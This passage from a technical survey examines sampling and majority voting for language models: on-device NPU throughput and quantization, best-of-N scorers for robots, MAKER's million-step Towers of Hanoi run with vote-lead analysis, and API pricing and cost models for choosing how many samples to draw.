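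Throughput still grows more slowly than the number of samples. The model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory, and the NPU can address only a limited amount. Hao and colleagues therefore left this layer on the CPU, where the work grows with each sample. At 16 samples, the layer took about half the computing time or more.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the NPU's part of a step takes the same time for any number of samples up to 32, the last layer takes a fixed time per sample, and the two parts are equal at 16 samples. Then $N$ samples together produce

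$$\frac{17N}{16+N}$$

times as many tokens per second as one sample. That is 5.7 times as many for eight samples and 8.5 times for 16. Each step takes 1.4 times as long with eight samples and 1.9 times as long with 16. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the attention step also slows down as samples are added.

### Fitting a compressed model into the tiles

Phones need compressed models. A common method, quantization, stores each weight as one of 16 levels (4 bits) and multiplies it by a scale shared by a group of weights. If the group is large, one extreme weight stretches the scale and the small weights lose most of their precision. Qualcomm's software supports only large groups. In that format, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 2.1% on MATH-500 and 3.4% on GSM8K, compared with 15.9% and 32.6% when small groups had their own scales. Voting over more samples would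 help little at such low accuracy.

Hao and colleagues used groups of 32 weights, which the matrix unit can't read directly. The slower vector unit first has to convert them to 16-bit numbers, and the matrix unit also needs them in an unusual order. In the ordinary format, the vector unit would have to scatter each group across the tile, so Hao and colleagues put the weights into the matrix unit's order before compressing them, to keep each group together in memory. They also packed eight groups side by side, because 256 weights of 4 bits exactly fill one of the vector unit's registers.

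Lookup tables replaced much of the remaining arithmetic. One table turns 4-bit values into 16-bit numbers, and another holds 32,768 precomputed exponentials for the attention step, where the number of exponentials grows with the number of samples. Together, the changes to the weights made matrix multiplication 9.7 to 19 times as fast as with the ordinary format, and the exponential table made its part of attention up to 2.2 times as fast. Hao and colleagues also had to work out the matrix unit's undocumented instructions from Qualcomm's compiled software.

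### A small model with a scorer against a larger model

Hao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on MATH-500 and GSM8K. With best-of-N, Qwen2.5-1.5B was more accurate than a single answer from the 3-billion-parameter version, and the 3B model was more accurate than a single answer from the 7B one. They also tried beam search, in which a scorer rates unfinished answers after each step and the software continues only the strong ones. With beam search, the 1.5B Qwen model and the 1B Llama model matched or slightly beat their 3B versions while using similar resources.

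Generating eight samples with Qwen2.5-1.5B also took less energy than generating one answer with the 3B model, and accuracy on the mathematics tests was about the same. The phone drew less than 5 watts with the 1.5B model and about 4.3 watts with the 3B model.

Both methods used a separate scoring model, Skywork-1.5B-PRM, which is about as large as the smaller Qwen model, so these are not results for a plain vote. The reported time and energy cover only writing the answers, not running the scorer.

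Cai and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of the time and energy the scorer could add. It would have to read 2,400 tokens to score eight answers of 300 tokens each. On a OnePlus 15, Qwen2.5-1.5B read 1,464 tokens per second on the NPU with Qualcomm's software, using 5.6 millijoules per token. A scorer at that speed would take 1.6 seconds and 13 joules. With the open-source program llama.cpp on the same NPU, it would take 21 seconds and about 180 joules. Writing one 300-token answer with the same model on the phone's CPU takes about 5.4 seconds and 29 joules. The scorer could therefore add little time and energy, or use more than any other step. Hao and colleagues' system reads prompts faster than their GPU baseline and sometimes matches Qualcomm's software, so the lower figures are more likely to apply.

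The scorer also needs memory. The 1.5B model took 1.3 GiB in total and the 3B model 2.4 GiB. A second 1.5B model in the same format would add roughly 1 GiB, which would use up most of the memory saved by choosing the smaller model.

The energy comparison also depends on where the larger model runs. The NPU is usually a poor choice for generating a single answer. Cai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B generated 55.7 tokens per second on the OnePlus 15's CPU and 23.0 on its NPU with Qualcomm's software, and that the NPU used about three times as much energy per token. For the 3B Llama model, the CPU used 0.21 joules per token, and the NPU used 0.29 or 0.71 depending on the software. Running the 3B model on the CPU would narrow the 1.5B model's advantage and might reverse it. The two studies used different software and mostly different phones, so their figures can't show whether it would.

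The NPU needs enough work at once to run efficiently. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a model that writes a whole block of tokens in parallel. Cai and colleagues estimate that changing how the CPU and NPU wait for each other, and slowing the CPU down, would cut the energy used to generate text by 53% but also reduce speed by 14%.

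Battery use is a minor concern for a single short question. A typical phone battery holds roughly 70,000 joules, so a 29-joule answer uses about 0.04% of it. Energy matters more for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens, or for an assistant that runs all day.

### Plain votes on a board for robots

*EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) tested plain majority votes on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a board for robots and vehicles that draws 15 to 60 watts. The models had 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The board processed each prompt once, then generated all the samples in one batch, with a limit of 128 tokens per sample.

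Up to eight samples added little time or energy. For the 14B model, energy per question rose by less than half at four samples and doubled at sixteen. Latency roughly doubled from one sample to 64. Power rose with the number of samples, from 14 to 25 watts for the smallest model and from about 25 to 35 watts for the other two. Even a single sample can be slow on this board, since generating 128 tokens takes about 3 seconds with the 1.5B model and 24 seconds with the 14B model.

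On MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, increasing the number of samples from one to 32 multiplied accuracy by about 1.5 to 1.8. With a limit of 512 tokens, the larger models stopped improving after four samples. The smaller ones gained even less and lost accuracy at 16.

The large gains at 128 tokens start from a low baseline. A single answer from the 8B reasoning model scored 37.9% at that limit, compared with 61.7% with no limit. Many samples probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so drawing more raised the chance that some would finish. If the 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold gain applies to this model, voting would raise its score to between 57% and 68%. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, which doesn't reason at length first, scored 58.3% with one answer in 6.6 seconds, while the reasoning model needs about 13 seconds to write 128 tokens. When time is short, choosing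 a suitable model may therefore help as much as voting.

### Compression can scatter the votes

Yang and colleagues ran five-answer majority votes on a MacBook Pro, using 200 problems from each benchmark. The table compares the vote with a single greedy answer, for weights stored in 16 bits and in 4 bits.

| Model | Weights | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, one answer | MATH-500, vote |
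|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16-bit | 39.0% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4-bit | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16-bit | 37.5% | 44.5% | 22.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4-bit | 15.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by 1.5 to 7 points. In every case, compression lowered accuracy by more than voting raised it. Compression also made the answers vary more. The Qwen model's most common answer received 42% of the votes on average with 16-bit weights and 35% with 4-bit weights. When the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one, the winning answer usually had at most two of the five votes.

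The accuracy lost to compression varies with the model and the method. On the Orin board, a different 4-bit method lowered accuracy on MMLU-Redux by 0.4 points for the 1.5B model, 3.8 for the 8B model and 0.5 for the 14B model.

Yang and colleagues also built a method that skips unnecessary votes. The model first writes a greedy answer, then a small classifier decides whether to draw more samples based on the model's confidence and the prompt's length and layout. The method skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the vote's accuracy, though with 400 questions per model, the true share of accuracy kept could be below 86%.

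They counted the saving in answers written, but skipping an answer may save very little on a phone's NPU. In the simple model above, a batch of five takes 1.24 times as long as one answer. When a question goes to a vote, writing one answer first and then four more takes 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 times as long as one answer. The classifier therefore saves time on average only if it skips at least 80% of the votes. It skipped that many for both versions of the Qwen model, but only 45% and 58% for the two versions of Gemma.

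### Robots that have to keep moving

Some robots use models that take in camera images and an instruction and produce a short series of movements. Two samples almost never contain exactly the same movements, so researchers can't take a majority vote and use best-of-N instead.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, sampled two candidate movements at a time and chose between them with a scorer of fewer than a million parameters, trained on the robot's own past successes and failures. On a real arm that takes 15 commands per second, success across three tasks rose from 44.7% to 67.3%, with 150 trials per method. The gain on one task, taking a cube out of a drawer, could be due to chance.

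In simulation, success rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, while the median time per decision rose only from 681 to 718 milliseconds. Picking one of the two candidates at random succeeded 77.5% of the time, so the benefit came from the scorer. Using GPT-6 as the judge took 7.4 seconds per decision. The real robot arm got its movements from a remote GPU server, so these results don't show how well a robot would do using only its own hardware.

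Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose among a model's samples without a separate scorer. They measured how much the model's probabilities changed when the software hid the instruction or the robot's position, and took the sample with the largest change. In 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 43.8% with one sample, 48.1% with four and 48.4% with 64. Processing the images and instruction once for all four samples cut latency by 45%. On a real arm, success with unfamiliar objects rose from 53.1% to 71.9%, but with only 32 trials per method.

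The cost of a slower decision depends on how long the robot can move before it needs the next one. In *vla.cpp* (2026), an arm carried out 25 movements at 20 per second, which takes 1.25 seconds, then stopped and waited for the model. With a round-trip latency of $L$ seconds, it makes about

$$\frac{25}{L + 1.25}$$

movements per second. The measured rate was 17.7 at a latency of 0.11 seconds and 5.0 at 3.65 seconds. If drawing several samples made each reply 40% slower, the arm would lose about 3% of its speed in the first case and 23% in the second.

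## A million steps in a row, each decided by vote

In a long chain of dependent steps, one mistake can spoil everything after it, so even a small error rate per step makes failure almost certain. Voting on every step can lower that rate enough for a model to complete a million steps without an error, provided the right answer is the model's most common one at every step. This takes only a few calls per step. The steps still have to run one after another, because each needs the result of the one before.

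### One call per move

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets $s$ steps in a row right with probability $p^s$. At $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Over a million steps, it is about $10^{-4365}$.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle makes it easy to test chains of steps of any length. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In 2025, researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to write out all the moves in one answer. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the models solved small versions but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

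In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt. Because the prompts leave out the rest of the history, they stay short, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

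### Sampling until one answer leads by k votes

For each move, MAKER draws samples until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. This lead is fixed, whereas Adaptive-Consistency requires a larger lead when the votes are split.

Suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability $p$ and to a single wrong answer with probability $1-p$. The right answer's lead starts at zero and goes up or down by one with each vote, until it reaches $k$ or $-k$. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he has won or lost a fixed number. Jakob Bernoulli discussed it in a book published in 1713.

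Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with $w$ wrong votes and $w+k$ right ones. Its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win, and the probability would be $(1-p)^{w+k}p^w$. The first sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$, whatever the value of $w$. Since one of the two answers always wins in the end, the right one wins with probability

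$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Under these assumptions only the lead matters, so a score of 10–7 is as strong a sign as 3–0 that the leading answer is right. The formula is also pessimistic, because wrong answers usually differ and split their votes.

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by $2p-1$ on average, so a move takes about $k/(2p-1)$ calls. The table shows the results for $p = 0.99$ over all 1,048,575 moves.

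| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no error in the whole run | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Raising $k$ by one makes an error 99 times less likely but adds only about one call per move. At $k=3$ the run would average about one error, and at $k=4$ about one run in a hundred would contain an error.

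### Calls grow faster than waiting time

To finish $s$ steps without an error with probability $t$, the required lead is about

$$k \approx \frac{\ln s + \ln\frac{1}{\ln(1/t)}}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

rounded up. It grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows as $s \ln s$. The votes on one step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only as $s$. The table assumes $p = 0.99$, a 95% chance of no error and one second per move.

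| Disks | Moves | Required lead | Total calls | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 3 | 3,100 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 4 | 4.3 million | 12 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 6 | 6.6 billion | 34 years |

More chips would not shorten the 12 days, because each move depends on where the previous one left the disks. The run would actually take somewhat longer, because the software has to wait for the slowest vote on each move, and at $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$ about 4% of moves need a second round of votes.

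One second per move is also optimistic. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used wrote 538 tokens per move on average. At 50 tokens per second, each move would take 11 seconds and the whole chain 131 days. Only faster generation, shorter answers or fewer steps would reduce the total time.

When Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates beforehand, they already knew the right position before every move, so they could send thousands of moves to the model at once instead of waiting for each one. That isn't possible when the answer to the task is unknown.

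Having each call produce several moves would not help much either, since the model would still have to write them in order. It would also cost more, because a call that writes 100 moves gets all of them right only 37% of the time at $p = 0.99$, and a vote needs complete lists that match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the run would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000.

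### Choosing the model by the cost of a successful run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves. They used each model's error rate to calculate the vote lead it would need for a 95% chance of no error, and then the cost of the whole puzzle. The table gives some of the projections in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, at prices from October 2025.

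| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per answer | Errors per move | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.20 | 1,104 | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $1.60 | 538 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | $4.40 | 535 | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $0.40 | 842 | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 588 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

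GPT-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1-mini, but the full run would cost 12 times as much because each move would take about 100 calls. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1-mini but needed the same lead in votes, so its higher price brought no benefit. Voting cannot help the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, because it got every test move wrong.

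Sampling with less randomness also saved money. At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4.1-mini made errors on 0.40% of moves and needed a lead of four votes, for a projected cost of $4,900. The table shows its results at 0.1. The most common answer was almost always right, so the extra variety that usually helps voting mostly added errors here.

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini with $k=3$ for the full run. GPT-OSS-20B was cheaper, but they found its hosting service less reliable. It also writes twice as many tokens per move, so it would take twice as long at the same speed. With GPT-4.1-mini's error rate of 0.22%, the formula gives a 98.9% chance that the run contains no error. The first three votes would agree on the right move more than 99% of the time, so later votes would add very little to the cost.

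### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't follow the requested format, and draws another. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. If a share $v$ of answers passes the checks, the cost rises by a factor of $1/v$.

The reason is that a confused model often writes too much. In one example, the model had to make the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1. It overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, counted three legal moves instead of one, and went back and forth over the contradiction until it reached the 2,048-token limit, while one of the shortest answers took 256 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

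Removing long answers mainly helped by making votes on the same move less likely to fail together. Long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, and the required lead stayed at three. If every move had the same error rate, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two moves in the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they allowed long answers and had software repair malformed ones. Discarding both kinds of answer eliminated some of these moves, but not all.

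The hardest move was number 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt lists each peg from bottom to top, but in some samples the model read one list in reverse. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These samples all had the same wrong move, but some put disk 13 at the start of the list in the resulting position and others put it at the end, so the software counted two different answers.

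With three answers receiving votes, a lead of exactly three after 18 votes means the right answer had between 8 and 10. If it had 8, the other two had 5 each and together outnumbered it. Meyerson and colleagues then drew more samples, and the right answer's lead kept growing.

A single move like this can limit how often the whole run succeeds. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 on one move and competes with one wrong answer. With $k=3$, the vote picks the right answer 77% of the time, so the run can't succeed more often than that, however reliable the other moves are. If the probability is 0.4, the vote is right 23% of the time, and raising $k$ to 10 lowers this to under 2%.

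Testing a sample of moves beforehand is unlikely to reveal such a case. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move.

### What the puzzle made easy

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and the strategy in MAKER's prompts was itself close to one. If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the model had to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how reliably a model can follow a plan over many steps, not to find a way to solve the puzzle. That is a fair defence of the test, but voting would be useful mainly on tasks that nobody can write such a program for, and the steps of those tasks are likely to vary more in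 difficulty.

They also answer the opposite objection, that the test is too strict because most real tasks can survive a few errors. They write that some safety-critical systems can't, and that a test allowing no errors exposes rare failures that a more lenient one would miss.

The division into steps was also given in advance, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only execution, which means following a plan, and not insight, which means coming up with one. Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, names planning and idea generation as the next step. Another advantage was that the software could compare answers exactly. For answers that can't be compared this way, Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two mean the same thing, but such a judge can make mistakes.

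A small experiment on multiplication removed one of these advantages by making GPT-4.1-mini find the steps itself. The model split each problem into two simpler ones and stated how to combine the results, and the software repeated this up to five levels deep. Further calls voted on the proposed splits and on the combined answers. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, to 100% for five-digit numbers and about 95% for six-digit numbers, well above what a single call achieved. Multiplication still has exact answers, however, and an ordinary calculator can do it.

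### A puzzle with a few hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, $n$ red pieces and $n$ blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colors by sliding and jumping. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, far fewer than the 20-disk puzzle needs. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and each call made one move. The table shows how often each method completed the puzzle in 50 runs.

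| Model | Pieces per colour | Moves | One answer per move | Vote with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

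With GPT-5.2, voting succeeded with 14 and 16 pieces per colour but never with 15 or 17, so the length of the chain doesn't explain the failures. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting on those few usually selects a wrong move. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move.

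The models usually chose the right move in Checkers Jumping and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. In a long run of identical red pieces, for example, o4-mini would leave one out. Each disk in the Towers of Hanoi has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers but did not test this. If numbering worked, part of MAKER's success would come from how the puzzle is written down.

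Their own method, LEAD, first asks the model for several separate answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then counts votes for the next move until one answer leads by three.

Some moves are hard only when they come first in an answer, so starting earlier helps. With 15 pieces per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there. Starting one move earlier raised this to 74%, and starting two moves earlier raised it to 100%. A disadvantage of MAKER's one-move calls is therefore that the model sees only the current position and may lose information that would have helped it.

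LEAD uses far more tokens than plain voting. With 13 pieces per colour, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per run with LEAD and 1.5 million with plain voting. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2's first answers often agreed on a wrong move, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70. The run then took 43.5 million tokens, 21 times as many as plain voting. LEAD was not always better, since with 14 pieces per colour a large Qwen model completed every run with plain voting but 84% of runs with LEAD.

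### Tasks that don't fit into a short prompt

MAKER's prompts contain the position of every disk, so the next call has all the information it needs. Anchan and Sen show that passing on this information matters as much as the voting. For a run of a million steps to have a reasonable chance of success, the probability of a wrong vote and the probability of losing something important between calls must each be about one in a million or less.

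They tested the second condition by having GPT-OSS-20B keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the model needed information from several steps back. In one version, the model handled the whole ledger in a single conversation. In the other, a new conversation began after every five transactions, starting from a note of about 300 tokens. Neither version used voting.

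| Transactions | Right final balance, one conversation | Right final balance, new conversation every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting the work helped at every length, because the model made more mistakes as the conversation grew. But each handover note lowered the chance of success by an estimated 3.5%. At that rate, a run with 100 handovers would succeed less than 3% of the time, even with no other errors. The estimate is rough, and its uncertainty range includes zero, but a million-step task would need a loss per handover tens of thousands of times smaller.

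In ordinary work with software tools, mistakes also tend to follow one another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a right one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of the difference may arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. If a wrong step does make the next one harder, preventing the first mistake helps more than the formula for independent steps would predict. But a system that can notice and undo mistakes doesn't need to get all million steps right the first time.

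Voting equally on every step would also waste many calls. *EGSS* (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about which tool to use next while fixing software. Most steps were close to routine, such as reading or editing a file, and only a few involved a real choice. MAKER draws extra votes when the samples disagree, but it still uses at least $k$ votes on every step. Skipping those votes on routine steps is risky when the model can be confidently wrong, as GPT-5.2 was with 17 pieces per colour.

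## What speed costs, and how many answers to draw

At the end of 2026, OpenAI charges twice its normal price for faster answers and half its normal price for answers that can wait up to a day. Google's rates are similar. The best number of samples depends largely on what a wrong answer costs. If a mistake costs a few dollars and the samples run in parallel, a majority vote over a dozen or more can be worth the expense. If mistakes are cheap, samples are expensive, or the samples tend to make the same errors, a single answer is better value.

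### Faster and slower service

Developers use commercial models through an API, which lets their software send requests, and they pay by the token. The table gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra as of late November 2026, from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

| Service | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, within about 24 hours | $4.00 | $20 | 0.5 |
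| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $5.60 | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $8.00 | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $16.00 | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $24.00 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $48.00 | $240 | 6 |

The 24 hours are a target. If OpenAI doesn't finish a batch in time, it cancels the rest and charges for the completed part, according to its *Batch API FAQ*.

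Fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast as standard service, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, a guide for developers. At full speed, a user pays twice as much and waits 60% less. *Ultrafast mode preview*, an August 2026 announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, gives ultrafast speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed, for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras.

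A vote can't be counted until its slowest sample finishes, so steady speed matters as much as high speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a commitment that GPT-5.6 Sol will run at more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI commits to 99.9% uptime but not to any speed.

Google charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.8 times as much for priority service, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. Google discounts batch processing by 50% (*Gemini Developer API pricing*). The price of Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model, doubled on December 1 to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

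### Paying for the prompt once

A user who sends the same prompt eight times pays for it eight times, unless the provider stores the processed prompt and charges less to reuse it. OpenAI's normal input price for GPT-6.2 Astra is $8 per million tokens. It charges $10 per million to store a prompt for 30 minutes, and $0.40 per million each time a request reuses it.

Eight samples of 1,000 tokens each cost $0.32 in output. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, sending it in full every time adds $0.13, while storing it once and reusing it adds about $0.03, so the total falls from $0.45 to $0.35. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the total falls from $0.96 to $0.45. The first request has to store the prompt before the others can reuse it, so eight requests sent at once may all be charged the full price. Sending one slightly ahead of the other seven avoids this but adds a short delay.

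The output gets no such discount. According to its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI also bills the reasoning that a model writes before its answer as output, even though the API doesn't show that text. A vote over eight one-word answers can therefore cost as much as eight long essays.

### Commercial modes that work in parallel

Some products already use extra computing on one question without asking the user to choose a number of samples. Google's Deep Think uses parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses at once (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 system card* (April 2026). Neither description mentions counting votes, and the products could combine the parallel lines of reasoning in other ways, for example by having a model read them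 all.

Deep Think requires a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Google warns on its help page that an answer may take a few minutes and that the number of questions is limited. Deep Think also uses up a subscriber's overall allowance faster than ordinary questions do. Until that allowance runs out, a subscriber pays nothing extra for one more question.

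OpenAI charges $30 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 Pro, 12 times the price of GPT-5.4, and some requests take several minutes. With GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models, developers switch on a "pro" mode instead. OpenAI charges the standard rate for all the tokens the model used to reach its final answer, so developers can see from the bill how much extra work the model did. OpenAI does not say whether this work runs in parallel. OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends the mode for difficult tasks where a small gain in quality matters, and advises developers to test it against the standard mode on their own tasks first.

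The same guide describes a multi-agent feature, in which one copy of GPT-5.6 coordinates several others working in parallel and combines their results. Unlike in sampling, each copy does a different part of the task. This can shorten the wait for one large job, whereas drawing extra answers to the same question never does.

### Accuracy minus the price of tokens and time

Huang and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding how much computing a question deserves. The utility of a method, such as a vote of eight, on a given question is

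$$U = a - (\lambda_T T + \lambda_L L),$$

where $a$ is the chance of a right answer, $T$ the number of output tokens and $L$ the latency in seconds. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_L$ state how much accuracy the user would give up to save one token or one second. If $\lambda_L$ is 0.002, for example, a method that takes ten seconds longer has to be at least two percentage points more accurate.

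The system has to predict accuracy, token use and latency before it answers. Huang and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the chance of a right answer from the question's text and the method's settings. For tokens and latency, they used each method's average on the training questions. These averages worked nearly as well as the true values, because token use and latency depended far more on the method than on the question.

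The tests of the rule used mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B, running on one A100 GPU. The system could choose among majority voting, best-of-N and beam search, and a scoring model with 7 billion parameters rated the answers for the last two. With no penalty on tokens and little on time, the system reached an accuracy of nearly 0.50 in about 40 seconds per question, while the methods that treated every question alike levelled off at lower accuracy.

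As the weights rose, the system chose beam search less often, sent most questions to lighter methods, and drew fewer samples. Raising the penalty on tokens alone also cut the waiting time. Beam search is slow and uses many tokens, so a user who wants to reduce either has reason to avoid it.

The experiment has only one generator, which is very small, and the latency includes scoring by a model more than four times its size. Huang and colleagues also measured one question at a time on a GPU with no other work. The rule gives every second of delay the same weight. A user who needs an answer within ten seconds loses little if it takes three seconds instead of two, but a great deal if it takes eleven instead of ten, so a deadline would need a different formula.

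### Putting a price on mistakes

The weights are easier to choose in dollars. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, by Zellinger and Thomson, sets a price for a mistake and for a unit of waiting time. If a mistake costs $c_E$, then $\lambda_T$ is the price of a token divided by $c_E$, and $\lambda_L$ is the price of a second of waiting divided by $c_E$. With these weights, the method with the highest utility also has the lowest total expected cost.

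In *VerilogMonkey*, Niu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models write chip designs in the Verilog language, a task where mistakes waste skilled labour. They drew up to 512 samples per problem and ran each one through a simulator to see whether it worked. Five hundred samples cost between $0.04 and $7.80 per problem, depending on the model and the benchmark.

On the VerilogEval benchmark, GPT-4o solved 64.1% of the problems with one sample and 87.2% with 512, for about $1.87 per problem, or about $8 per additional solved problem. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 54.5% to 76.9% for $0.16 per problem, or about $0.70 per additional solved problem. Niu and colleagues estimate that an American hardware engineer earns about $11,000 a month, which is a little over $1 per working minute, so $8 pays for about seven and a half minutes of an engineer's time.

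These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulator could recognise a working design. A vote without such a checker would have gained less from the same samples. But the comparison shows why it is usually a mistake to look only at the price of tokens. On tasks that would otherwise take a professional an hour, hundreds of samples can cost less than one failure.

### A worked decision

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability 0.6. A sample costs $0.02 and takes 20 seconds, about the price and time of 1,000 output tokens from Gemini 4 Carbon at 50 tokens per second. Waiting costs $1 a minute, close to the engineer's pay, and a wrong answer costs $5.

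The total cost of a vote of $N$ samples is then

$$C_N = 0.02N + \frac{W_N}{60} + 5\,(1-A_N),$$

where $W_N$ is the wait in seconds and $A_N$ the accuracy of the vote, which for $p=0.6$ rises from 0.600 with one sample to 0.683 with five and 0.753 with eleven. For samples that run in parallel, the example uses the rough rule $W_N = 20N^{1/6}$, which gives 26 seconds for five samples and 30 for eleven.

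| Samples | Wait | Cost of tokens | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 s | $0.02 | $0.33 | $2.00 | $2.35 |
| 5, one after another | 100 s | $0.10 | $1.67 | $1.59 | $3.35 |
| 5 in parallel | 26 s | $0.10 | $0.43 | $1.59 | $2.12 |
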